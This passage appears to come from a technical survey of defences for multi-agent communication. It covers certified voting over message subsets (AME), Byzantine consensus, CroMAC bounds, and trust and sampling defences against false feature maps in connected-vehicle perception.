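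Training against learned attackers carried over better, though not perfectly. In that hallway, the MA3C team succeeded 98% of the time against learned attackers but only 79% under random noise, even though noise seems like the easier disturbance. The noise result varied considerably between runs. In the four-region version of Gold Panner, the MA3C team succeeded 81% of the time against learned attackers and 88% under noise, while the team trained on noise succeeded 41% of the time against learned attackers and 88% under noise.

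DMAC offers more encouraging evidence. It blocks messages during training, then replaces them with false ones in testing. Under the learned attack, T2MAC teams trained with DMAC kept 70% to 75% of their clean performance, compared with 34% to 50% for ordinary teams. Relying less on any one channel evidently helps whether that channel is blocked or carrying false messages.

Li and colleagues trained their method only against hostile actions, but found that it also held up when an attacker corrupted one agent's observations. The defence built for false observations did not cope with hostile actions. Li and colleagues explain that false observations do harm only by changing what an agent does. A fully hostile agent could do anything that an agent with corrupted observations might do, so a team prepared for the worst actions of one member is also prepared for corrupted observations.

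The same argument applies to a false message only if the message misleads a single receiver. A lie sent to the whole team can change the actions of several honest agents at once, which a team trained with one hostile member has not encountered.

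## Voting over subsets of messages, with a guarantee

Testing a team against trained attackers shows only how it copes with those attackers. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that no attacker of a stated kind can push a robot's action or reward outside stated bounds. Such a proof is called a certificate. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a receiver that decides what to do by a vote among many small subsets of its messages. The certificate holds whatever a minority of the messages contain, but it guarantees less than it first appears to, and the vote can overrule an honest robot that alone has seen something important.

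### Traitors among the generals

The idea of tolerating a fixed number of liars is much older than learned communication. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the Byzantine generals problem, from which Byzantine agents get their name. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some of them are traitors. Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells general A to attack, and general B tells A that the order was to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because B would have to show A the commander's signed order.

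Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a speed or a meeting point. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc et al., 2013) analysed a simple rule for this called W-MSR. At each step, a robot drops the $F$ highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own and the $F$ lowest of those below, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones. Suppose a robot at 0.25 hears 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35 and 9, and $F = 1$. It drops 9 and 0.20, and with equal weights it moves to 0.28.

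*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) states what such a rule must achieve. The honest agents' values must stay within a range set by their own starting values and converge on a single value. Convergence can fail even when nobody lies. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a network of two groups that start with different values. If each agent hears its own group and just one member of the other, each agent discards the one outside value as extreme, and neither group's values ever change, even if more links are added within each group.

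The rule therefore needs a network in which outside information can get into a group. According to *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024), a network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. When no honest agent has more than $F$ bad neighbours, a $(2F+1)$-robust network is enough for agreement. Nine agents that all hear one another form a 5-robust network, because the smaller of any two groups has at most four members, each with at least five neighbours outside the group. These nine agents can tolerate two liars. Sparser networks are much harder to analyse, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) describes the general structure of robust networks as an open problem.

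Robots that send learned messages may have no such number to agree on, but each receiver still must choose one action, so it can hold the vote on actions instead of messages.

### Many small decisions in place of one

Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a method by Sun and colleagues, assumes that an agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages, one from each of the others. At every step, an attacker may replace up to $C$ of these messages with any content, where $C$ is less than half of $N-1$. The receiver does not know which messages were replaced.

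During training, nobody attacks. At each step the agent receives $k$ of its messages, drawn at random, and learns to act on those and its own history. The result is a policy $\hat\pi$ that is used to working with only a few messages. In use, the agent runs the same policy once for every possible subset of $k$ messages and collects the actions it proposes. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes:

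$$\tilde\pi(\tau, \mathbf{m}) = \arg\max_a \; \#\big\{\, S : |S| = k,\ \hat\pi(\tau, \mathbf{m}_S) = a \,\big\},$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's history, $S$ is a subset of its messages $\mathbf{m}$, and $\#$ counts the subsets that lead to action $a$. If actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, the agent takes the median of the proposals separately for each number in the action. Since there is only one network, training takes no extra computation, but acting does. With ten agents and $k = 2$, the agent runs its policy 36 times per step.

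### Fifteen clean pairs and thirteen tainted ones

In a team of nine agents, each agent receives eight messages. With $k = 2$, these form 28 pairs. If two of the messages are false, the six honest messages form 15 clean pairs. The other 13 pairs are tainted, meaning that they contain at least one false message.

In the worst case, all 13 tainted pairs vote for the same action. So if some action gets 14 votes or more, at least one clean pair must have voted for it. That is the whole proof of the action guarantee. In general, the leading action needs more votes than there are tainted subsets:

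$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

Here $u_{\max}$ is the number of votes for the leading action. The agent can check this condition at every step because it already counts the votes and doesn't need to know which messages are false. It only has to assume a value for $C$.

For continuous actions, the clean subsets must outnumber the tainted ones:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac12 \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

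With 28 proposals, the median lies halfway between the 14th and 15th smallest. If all 13 tainted proposals are higher than the clean ones, the 14th and 15th are still clean, and the same is true if they are all lower. So the median always lies within the range of the clean proposals. Unlike the vote condition, this one depends only on $N$, $C$ and $k$, so the designer can check it in advance.

The table shows how quickly both guarantees weaken as each subset gets larger. All rows are for nine agents.

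| Messages per subset ($k$) | Subsets | Clean subsets with 2 false messages | Votes needed to certify an action | Most false messages allowed with continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 37 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 56 | 0 |

With triples, two false messages leave only 20 clean subsets out of 56, so the continuous condition fails. An action from a list would need 37 votes, so even if every clean triple agreed, 17 tainted ones would have to vote with them, which an attacker could prevent. Larger subsets give each decision more information, which improves performance when there is no attack. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the continuous condition for the number of false messages the designer expects.

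The worst case assumes that an attacker controls every tainted vote, which is harsh. Only one of the 13 tainted pairs is entirely false. The other 12 each contain one honest message, which the attacker would have to outweigh every time.

### From one safe action to a whole run

A robot takes many actions in a row, so Sun and colleagues also give guarantees for total reward. They call an action benign if the policy would choose it for at least one subset of the original, honest messages. If the vote condition holds at every step, every action under attack is benign. The same sequence of actions could then have occurred without an attack, in a run where the agent happened to draw the right subset each time. It follows that

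$$\min_{\text{attacked runs}} r(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{\text{honest runs}} r(\hat\pi),$$

where $r$ is the total reward. The worst result under attack is no worse than the worst result the policy could get from randomly chosen honest subsets. (The formal statement requires the continuous condition as well, and assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed.)

With continuous actions, the median may be an action that no honest subset proposed, so this argument does not work. Sun and colleagues instead measure how much the choice within the honest range can matter. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference it makes to the immediate reward, and $\epsilon_P$ the largest difference it makes to the probabilities of the next state. If $D$ is the largest gap in value between the honest and the attacked agent, one step of the task gives

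$$D \le \epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P + \gamma D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D \le \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest size any value can have and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

This bound can easily be too loose to be useful. Suppose a robot loses 0.5 points per step until it finishes and $\gamma = 0.99$, so its value lies between −50 and 0. Even if $\epsilon_R$ is zero and $\epsilon_P$ is only 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 49.5, nearly the whole range. The bound is even looser if the robot's motion is deterministic, because two slightly different accelerations then lead to different positions, and $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2 no matter how close those positions are. The guarantee that the action stays within the honest range is therefore much more informative than the guarantee about reward.

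### Food, stock and handwritten digits

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* presents Sun and colleagues' proofs and their experiments on three tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents look for food of their own colour and avoid poison. An agent that sees another's food sends that agent its own position and sensor readings in a fixed format of eight numbers. Each agent loses 0.5 points for every step on which it still has food to find, so one that still has food to find after 200 steps scores −100, before penalties for touching poison.

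In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, each of whom picks a distributor at random. The distributors share the demand they have seen, and each loses points when its stock doesn't match its own demand. In the third task, nine agents move around an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection. Each agent sees a 5-by-5-pixel patch of the 28-by-28-pixel image and exchanges learned messages with the others. After five steps, the group names the digit.

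The simple attackers did not learn: in FoodCollector they set every number in a message to 1 or −1 at random, and in InventoryManager they misreported demand in ways that looked natural. If a distributor had sold 14, 9 and 7 units, one attack swapped the highest and lowest figures and reported 7, 9 and 14. Another reflected each figure about the average of 10 and reported 6, 11 and 13. A third shuffled the figures. The adaptive attackers trained by reinforcement learning to minimize one victim's reward. In the digit task, they altered the messages every agent received.

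The comparisons were a policy with no defence and one that had trained in alternation with two learned attackers. AME used $k = 2$, which covers two false messages in teams of nine or ten. Sun and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs and plotted the rewards without listing them, so only the pattern is clear:

| Condition | No defence | Adversarial training | AME |
|---|---|---|---|
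| One or two attackers | Reward drops sharply | Reward drops sharply | Close to its reward without attack |
| Three attackers, outside the guarantee | Reward drops sharply | Reward drops sharply | Still better than both |

Under adaptive attack, the two comparison policies sometimes did worse than an agent that never communicated. Adversarial training did no better than having no defence, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the number of agents, how much the messages could be changed, and the agent's uncertainty about which messages were false. MA3C, which trained against a population of attackers, was more successful, but its attackers could change messages only within a limit.

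With three attackers and nine agents, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the attackers could in theory decide every vote. However, only three pairs consist entirely of false messages, which probably explains much of AME's remaining strength. In the digit task, AME also performed well when six of each agent's eight messages were random, which leaves a single clean pair. Random messages don't reinforce one another, so the votes based on them may scatter or depend on whatever else the agent knows.

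Another test casts some doubt on how much the voting contributes. When there are too many subsets to try, an agent can draw a smaller number $D$ at random and count only those votes. In FoodCollector, with two attackers, reward fell as $D$ became smaller, but even at $D = 1$ the agent was much more robust than the undefended one. With $D = 1$ there is no vote, and the agent acts on one random pair of messages, which has a 54% chance of containing none from an attacker. Some of AME's robustness must therefore come from training on two messages at a time, which teaches the agent to rely less on messages and more on its own sensors.

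Drawing fewer subsets also weakens the guarantee. For continuous actions with two false messages, the chance that clean pairs form a majority is 54% when one pair is drawn and only 57% when five are. Sun and colleagues object to a similar method from image classification because its guarantee holds only with high probability for a single decision, and the probability that it holds for every decision shrinks over a long run. The same objection applies to AME when it samples subsets.

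### What the guarantee leaves to the attacker

"Benign" here covers anything the policy might do with some honest subset of messages, including a mistake. Suppose that without an attack, 26 of the 28 pairs would send a robot left and two would send it right, into a dead end. An attacker then replaces two messages that are in neither of those two pairs. The clean pairs split 13 to 2 in favour of left. If the attacker can make all 13 tainted pairs vote right, right wins by 15 votes to 13. Because 15 is more than the number of tainted pairs, the vote condition holds and the certificate covers the turn into the dead end.

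The reward guarantee has the same weakness over time. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers estimate the worst honest reward by running the policy during training. In this example, randomly drawn pairs would send the robot the wrong way ten times in a row only about once in 290 billion attempts, so no realistic amount of training would reveal that outcome. An attacker that can sway the tainted pairs could cause it every time.

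The median gives an attacker similar freedom. If all 13 tainted proposals are at one end, the median is the average of the two most extreme clean proposals at that end. This does little harm if the clean proposals are close together. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car whose honest messages suggest 40 or 50 miles per hour, where 45 is also safe. They acknowledge that some actions within the range may be unsafe. If some proposals steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the median, like an average, may be to go straight ahead.

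The vote condition must also hold at every step, and with two false messages it can require 14 of the 15 clean pairs to agree. Such agreement is plausible when one direction is obviously best, but much less likely when several are equally good. Sun and colleagues report rewards but not how often the votes reached the threshold, so it is unclear how much of each run the certificate covered. A robot could at least treat a failed check as a warning and slow down or fall back on its own sensors.

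As with the Gaussian process filter, the designer has to decide in advance how many false messages to allow for. That number may need to be larger than the number of liars. In a GNN that passes information over several hops, an honest robot may relay part of a lie, so one liar can corrupt several incoming messages, all of which count towards $C$.

The tasks also suited the method. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, one agent's actions don't affect another's, so the agents need to share information but not to coordinate. The reward proof covers one agent while the others keep to fixed policies, so it doesn't rule out failures of coordination. For example, if two robots must enter a doorway together, one may go while the other waits. The team then fails even though some honest subset of messages supports each robot's action.

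### Outvoting the only witness

Sun and colleagues base AME on the observation that honest messages usually overlap and suggest similar decisions. When they don't overlap, a vote can discard an important message that only one teammate can provide. Suppose all eight of a robot's teammates are honest, but only one has seen that the floor ahead has collapsed. Its warning appears in 7 of the 28 pairs of messages. Even if the warning leads the policy to stop in all 7, the other 21 pairs may produce votes to drive on. Since 21 is more than 13, driving on would count as benign under the certificate.

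This can happen in a team with no attackers at all, and no choice of $k$ avoids it without giving up protection. A single message appears in a share $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets:

$$\text{one witness controls a majority:}\ \ \frac{k}{N-1} > \frac12, \qquad \text{one liar does not:}\ \ \frac{k}{N-1} < \frac12 .$$

They cannot both be true, because the vote treats the two senders alike. With eight messages, a lone witness appears in a majority of the subsets from $k = 5$ upwards, but from $k = 4$ the continuous guarantee no longer covers even one false message. With pairs ($k = 2$), at least one of two witnesses appears in 13 of the 28 subsets, just under half, and at least one of three appears in 18.

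A single teammate's report of food can still decide the action if the other votes are split. In the version of FoodCollector with a list of actions, an agent chooses from nine (eight directions and staying put). Pairs of messages that contain no information about its food may well disagree about where to go, so the report's seven votes for one direction could be the largest group. That may help to explain how AME used honest reports well in a task where only one or two teammates may have seen a given piece of food. But seven votes are too few for a certificate that allows for two false messages, and a single false report of food would also get seven votes.

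Yu and colleagues found that AME, a consensus defence, can hurt performance when information is less widely shared. In their tests, it badly slowed teams that were not under attack. Those teams had five members, so each agent received four messages, and a single false message would taint three of the six possible pairs. Clean subsets therefore outnumber tainted ones only when each subset holds one message ($k = 1$). If only one teammate has found the prey, its message then gets one vote in four.

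Sun and colleagues also propose removing suspicious messages before the vote, so that $k$ can be larger. They compare the action suggested by each message alone with the median of the suggested actions. In 20 episodes with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents' messages led to clearly more unusual actions than the honest agents' messages. In a team of 30 with three false messages, the largest $k$ that satisfies the continuous condition is 5, and it rises to 8 if the agent correctly removes one of them. However, if only one robot has seen a hazard, its message will also suggest an unusual action. If the agent removes that message by mistake, it loses the warning, and the guarantee no longer holds at $k = 8$ because all three false messages remain.

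### Small changes to every message

A defense can assume a limit on how much an attacker changes each message, instead of on how many messages it changes. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real attacker or a noisy network may affect every channel at once, which AME's assumption rules out. Their method, CroMAC, allows every message to change, as long as no number in it changes by more than $\epsilon$.

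CroMAC treats the messages as different views of the same state, like photographs of one room from several corners. The receiver encodes each message as a distribution over a few hidden features, then multiplies the distributions together. This gives a joint estimate in which the more precise views count for more. A technique called interval bound propagation then tracks how far the estimate and the value of each action could move. If the inputs to a network layer have centres $c$ and can each move by up to $r$, then a layer that computes $Wx + b$ gives outputs with

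$$\text{centre } Wc + b, \qquad \text{largest movement } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. Repeating this through every layer gives a lowest and a highest possible value for each action.

Suppose the joint estimate contains one number, $z$. The receiver puts $z$ at 0.5, but an attack could have moved this value by up to 0.2. Going left is worth $10z$, and going right is worth $3 + 2z$.

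| Action | Value at $z = 0.5$ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Right | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

An ordinary agent goes left, while an agent that compares lowest values goes right. Going right guarantees it at least 3.6, but gives it one point less than going left if the messages were honest. To make such conflicts rarer, CroMAC trains the network so that the ranges for different actions overlap as little as possible.

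During training, CroMAC computes action values from an encoding of the true state, which the simulator supplies. A real agent has only messages, so the method also trains the joint estimate from messages to match that encoding. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting link between messages and action values implicit. How far the certificate's bounds apply to a real agent depends on how closely the estimate matches the encoding, and training does not guarantee an exact match.

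Yuan and colleagues tested CroMAC in a food-gathering game, a traffic junction, Hallway and two StarCraft battles. They report that it matched or outperformed several other methods, and that AME did poorly in complex tasks. Their attacker used the gradient to make a single small change to the messages at each step. The attackers in the AME tests instead learned over many episodes, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

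The two research groups disagree about which attacks are realistic. Sun and colleagues point out that limiting the size of changes to a message excludes attacks that replace one word in a sentence, since this can change the message greatly. Yuan and colleagues reply that limiting the number of altered messages excludes noise on every channel. Both objections are correct, as the earlier example of a crowded corridor shows. In that example, three neighbours honestly report 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. AME with $k = 1$ allows for one false message, and CroMAC is set here to allow for changes of up to 0.05.

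| Attack | Reports received | Covered by AME | Covered by CroMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large lie | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | Yes | No |
| A small change to every report | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Two large lies | 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | No | No |

A lying teammate resembles the first row because it controls its whole message, and interference on a shared radio channel resembles the second. Other certificates for cooperative teams do not cover messages. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, certified teams of two and four agents trained with QMIX and VDN, which do not use communication.

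In the third row, the liars outnumber the honest neighbour, and no rule that treats all senders alike can identify the liars from the reports alone. The robot needs other evidence, such as the physical radio channel that Ballotta and colleagues used. Its own sensors can sometimes provide this evidence if they cover part of the scene that a neighbour describes.

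## Vehicles that share what their sensors see

Connected vehicles can often check messages in this way, because each vehicle's sensors cover part of the scene its partners describe. The vehicles share what they see so that each can detect objects hidden from it, a practice called collaborative perception. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who runs into the road from behind a parked car. The approaching vehicle cannot see the child, but another vehicle nearby may. A false message could stop the approaching vehicle from detecting the child, or make it brake for a child who isn't there.

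### Raw data, features or objects

A vehicle can share its sensor data at three stages of processing. In early sharing, it sends the raw data, which loses nothing but takes up the most bandwidth and leaves all the processing to the receiver. In late sharing, it sends a list of the objects it has detected, which takes only a few numbers but leaves out much of the context. In intermediate sharing, it runs the first layers of its detection network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the ground around the vehicle as seen from above.

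Wang and colleagues compared early, intermediate and late sharing using lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. They scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the system misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. A detected box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. A vehicle on its own scored 68.5, compared with 86.3 for late sharing, 88.5 for early sharing and 89.9 for intermediate sharing.

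V2VNet, their intermediate method, combines the feature maps with a GNN that runs entirely on the receiver's computer. Each vehicle within 70 metres is a node. The receiver corrects each map for the delay since its sender recorded it, then shifts and rotates the maps to align them. A small network compares the maps where they overlap, and the GNN averages the results at each node. A learned gate controls how much this average changes the node's existing state. After several rounds, the final layers draw boxes around objects and predict the objects' movement over the next three seconds.

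The receiver gets each sender's map separately, so it can leave any of them out. The maps are hard to inspect, though, because their numbers mean little to a person. Existing standards avoid this difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* that the message formats from the standards bodies SAE and ETSI support sharing detected objects. Intermediate sharing is therefore further from use on the road than late sharing, but most of the research on attacks and defences concerns intermediate sharing.

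### One altered feature map

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when one vehicle sends V2VNet an altered map. They used real lidar recordings and a simulator that worked out what other vehicles in each scene would have seen. The attacker knew the whole network and could change each number in its map only slightly, so the altered map looked normal. Random changes of the same size did no harm. The table gives average precision, measured as before.

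| Method | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet, no attack | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| V2VNet, one attacker | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| V2VNet with a median, no attack | 82.1 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| V2VNet with a median, one attacker | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |
| Plain average instead of a GNN, one attacker | 0.9 | 12.9 | 41.8 |

With only two vehicles, the attack made detection nearly useless. Adding honest vehicles reduced the effect of the false map, and with six vehicles the receiver probably still did better than it would have alone, judging by the score of 68.5 without sharing in the earlier tests. Using the median helped further, though it lowered the score by about two points when all six vehicles were honest. That loss is much smaller than the one Mitchell and colleagues found in floor covering, perhaps because several vehicles often see the same car.

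Dilution works less well against several attackers. With three attackers among four vehicles, the score fell to 24.3 when each attacker worked alone and to 12.1 when they coordinated.

An attacker without access to the victim's network did far less damage. Tu and colleagues tested this by designing the attack on a substitute network they had trained. With two vehicles, the score dropped only from 82.2 to 81.3, because separately trained networks describe the same scene with different numbers. When the attacker could also intercept real messages and train its substitute to imitate them, the strongest attack lowered the score to 71.8. Keeping the network secret offers little protection against a team member, which normally has a copy of the shared network.

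Adversarial training recovered almost all the lost performance when the network was trained against as many attackers as it faced. With four vehicles, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one attacker and 90.1 with none. It scored only 75.3 against three attackers, but a network trained against three scored 88.5, far better than a vehicle on its own, even though all the receiver's partners were attackers. This was possible only because the attackers made small changes to true maps, which left most of the accurate information in place.

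Training against one kind of attack may also fail against another. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used a looser measure that required only 50% overlap. On this measure, a network trained against one attack scored 75.6 against that attack but 43.2 against a different one, below the 64.1 of a vehicle that ignored its partners.

### Partners that agree with the receiver

Li and colleagues therefore proposed ROBOSAC, a defence that needs no knowledge of the attack. The receiver first detects objects from its own data alone. It then picks a few partners at random, adds their feature maps and detects objects again. If the two sets of boxes agree well enough, it uses the combined result. Otherwise it tries another random group, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

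The number of attempts depends on the share of attackers, $\eta$, and the number of partners wanted, $s$. If each partner drawn is honest with probability $1-\eta$, a group contains no attacker with probability $(1-\eta)^s$. All $N$ groups contain an attacker with probability $[1-(1-\eta)^s]^N$. To find a clean group with probability $p$, the receiver therefore needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\big[1-(1-\eta)^s\big]} \right\rceil ,$$

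where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose one partner in five is an attacker and the receiver wants three honest partners with 99% probability. A group is clean with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so the receiver needs $0.488^N \le 0.01$. This gives $N \ge 6.42$, or seven attempts.

The formula is too optimistic for small teams because it treats the draws within a group as independent. With five partners and one attacker, only four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the attacker. Each attempt therefore has a 0.4 chance of drawing such a group, and the receiver needs ten attempts for a 99% chance of drawing at least one. Li and colleagues measured the three success rates below with five partners, and the exact probabilities are much closer to two of them than the formula's estimates are.

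| Attackers | Partners wanted | Attempts from formula | Success by formula | Exact probability | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | At least 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | At least 99% | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | At least 99% | 86% | 86% |

A receiver can improve on this by remembering which groups it has already rejected. If one of five partners is an attacker, six of the ten possible groups of three include the attacker, so a receiver that never repeats a group is certain to find a clean one by the seventh attempt.

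The tests used one 100-frame scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, with six vehicles at a junction. One of the receiver's five partners was an attacker. By the stricter 70% measure, the receiver scored 39.0 with no defence and 60.1 using only its own sensors. With ROBOSAC and up to seven attempts, it scored 74.7, close to the 76.0 it scored with three partners known to be honest. It would have scored 79.8 with five honest partners, so the defence kept about three quarters of the benefit of sharing.

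Each attempt took 27 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and detection from the receiver's own data took 17 milliseconds. Seven attempts plus that detection take about 206 milliseconds, slightly more than the 200 milliseconds between lidar frames in this dataset. The receiver usually needed two or three attempts and processed 14 frames per second. If its partners stayed the same, it could keep a group it had already found and process 37 frames per second.

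Li and colleagues also dealt with the case where the receiver doesn't know the share of attackers. The receiver starts by trusting everyone and tries smaller groups if the results disagree. Estimating the share took about eight attempts with one attacker and 59 with four, spread over several frames.

### Searching by halves

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with a search that doesn't require knowing what share of the partners are attackers. The receiver splits its partners into two groups and compares each group's combined result with its own. It accepts any group that agrees and keeps splitting any group that disagrees until it has isolated the attackers.

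CP-Guard reduces the number of checks most in large teams with few attackers. It can find one attacker among 100 partners in about seven rounds of two checks, instead of 100 separate checks. The reduction is much smaller with only five partners, since checking them one at a time would take exactly five checks. Hu and colleagues report that CP-Guard averages 4.8 checks with one attacker and 6.6 with two, compared with 4.9 and 10.4 for ROBOSAC. Its main advantage in a small team is that it never needed more than eight checks, whereas ROBOSAC once needed 46.

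A large group that includes an attacker might also pass the check, because combining many maps reduces the effect of a false one. But the false map would do less harm while the group stayed large.

Hu and colleagues tested CP-Guard on V2X-Sim too, but had the vehicles label every part of a map as road, pavement, pedestrian and so on. The score was the average overlap between the predicted and true areas. It was 40.5 with honest partners, 37.1 for what appears to be a vehicle on its own, and between 14.3 and 29.8 for an undefended vehicle, depending on which of three attacks it faced. CP-Guard raised the scores under attack to between 38.0 and 39.3. Most of that gain came from rejecting attackers, since sharing with honest partners added only 3.4 points. CP-Guard kept about two thirds of those points under two of the attacks and a quarter under the third.

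A later method, *CP-Guard+* (2025), looks for attackers by examining the feature maps themselves. Its designers did not test it against attackers that adapt to it, and they warn that busy, changing scenes may cause false alarms. A survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), describes another method, which learns how consistent the observations of each pair of vehicles are and gives suspicious partners less weight.

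### The object behind the lorry

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard both judge partners by how well they agree with the receiver, but partners are most useful when they report something the receiver can't see. For example, a check might divide the number of objects in both sets of detections by the number in either, so an object that only the partner sees would lower the partner's score.

| What the partner adds | Agreement |
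|---|---|
| One real pedestrian hidden behind a lorry | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| One invented pedestrian behind the lorry | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Ten real cars round a corner | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Thirty false objects | 10/40 = 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.4 would reject the flood of false objects and accept the hidden pedestrian and the cars round the corner, but it would also accept the invented pedestrian. Raising it to 0.6 would reject the ten real cars and still accept the invented pedestrian. No threshold can separate the first two rows, because the receiver has no view of its own to compare with either report.

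The threshold tests by Hu and colleagues show the same trade-off. A check that was too lenient let attackers through, and the score dropped to 26.0. When the check was too strict, the receiver rejected honest partners and scored 37.5, barely more than it would have alone.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, ROBOSAC, assumes an attack changes the output a great deal. In 2023 they knew of no attack that was both subtle and dangerous. Liu and colleagues later tested ROBOSAC against attackers that removed a single object from their feature maps, and it rejected 3.9% of attackers and 3.5% of honest partners. When attackers invented one object instead, it rejected 1.9% of each. ROBOSAC was almost useless against these attacks, and hiding one approaching car is enough to cause a crash.

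### Trust that builds up over time

A receiver can gather more evidence by following the same objects and partners from frame to frame. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) estimate how far to trust each vehicle and each object that the vehicles report. Vehicles and roadside sensors send the objects they detect to a central computer, along with an estimate of what they can see. They make this estimate by ray tracing, which follows each laser beam until something blocks it. If a vehicle fails to report an object, the computer counts this against the vehicle, the object or both, unless something such as a lorry was blocking the vehicle's view.

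The computer stores the evidence for and against each vehicle as two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A new piece of evidence has a value $v$ between 0 (inconsistent) and 1 (consistent) and a confidence $c$, and the update is

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + c\,v, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + c\,(1-v), \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The full method also gradually discounts old evidence and can give negative evidence extra weight. Hallyburton and Pajic tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on scenes with four vehicles or roadside sensors. They report that it removed 94% of the tracking error caused by attacks and identified compromised vehicles with nearly 90% accuracy. The method requires a trustworthy central computer, but it doesn't assume that any vehicle is trustworthy from the start. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) also proposes a defence for teams in which no vehicle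 is trusted.

This method is weak because it combines the evidence about all the objects a vehicle reports. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1, and in each of ten frames a vehicle reports nine objects truthfully and lies about one. With full confidence in all the evidence, $\alpha$ reaches 91 and $\beta$ reaches 11, so the vehicle's trust is 0.89. If the computer kept a separate record for the object the vehicle lies about, $\alpha$ would stay at 1 and $\beta$ would reach 11, so the trust for that object would be only 0.08.

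Liu and colleagues built this idea into a method called SABER. It keeps MATE's overall trust estimate for each vehicle and adds a running count for each pair of vehicle and nearby object. The count rises when the vehicle's reports about that object look wrong and falls when they look right. Once the count passes a limit, SABER opens a separate trust record for that pair. The vehicle's overall trust can't exceed the lowest trust value in its records.

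The separate record depends on what the other vehicles report. Let $q$ be the probability that the object exists according to everyone except the vehicle under examination. SABER weights each piece of evidence by

$$w = \lambda\,|2q - 1| ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant of at least 1. If the others are sure either way, the weight is close to $\lambda$. If they have no information, $q$ is 0.5 and the weight is zero.

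Liu and colleagues tested SABER on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, in scenes with three to five vehicles, including one attacker. Each attack lasted ten frames. The table shows the percentage of vehicles each method flagged when the attacker altered its feature map to remove or invent one object. LUCIA, an earlier defence, looks for disagreement between feature maps.

| Method | Object removed: attackers | Object removed: honest | Object invented: attackers | Object invented: honest |
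|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCIA | 30.0 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| MATE | 94.7 | 26.0 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| SABER | 85.9 | 1.3 | 87.6 | 1.4 |

MATE caught more of the attackers that removed an object, but it also flagged about a quarter of honest vehicles, even before the attack began. LUCIA did better against an attack that altered the whole map, catching 91% of attackers and flagging 3% of honest vehicles.

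SABER works much better when it leaves a vehicle's own reports out of $q$. In tests with late sharing, it caught 90% of attackers that removed an object and all of those that invented one. When Liu and colleagues included each vehicle's own reports in $q$ and kept the same threshold, the detection rates fell to 6% and zero. Changing the threshold could restore detection, but only with more false alarms than the full method.

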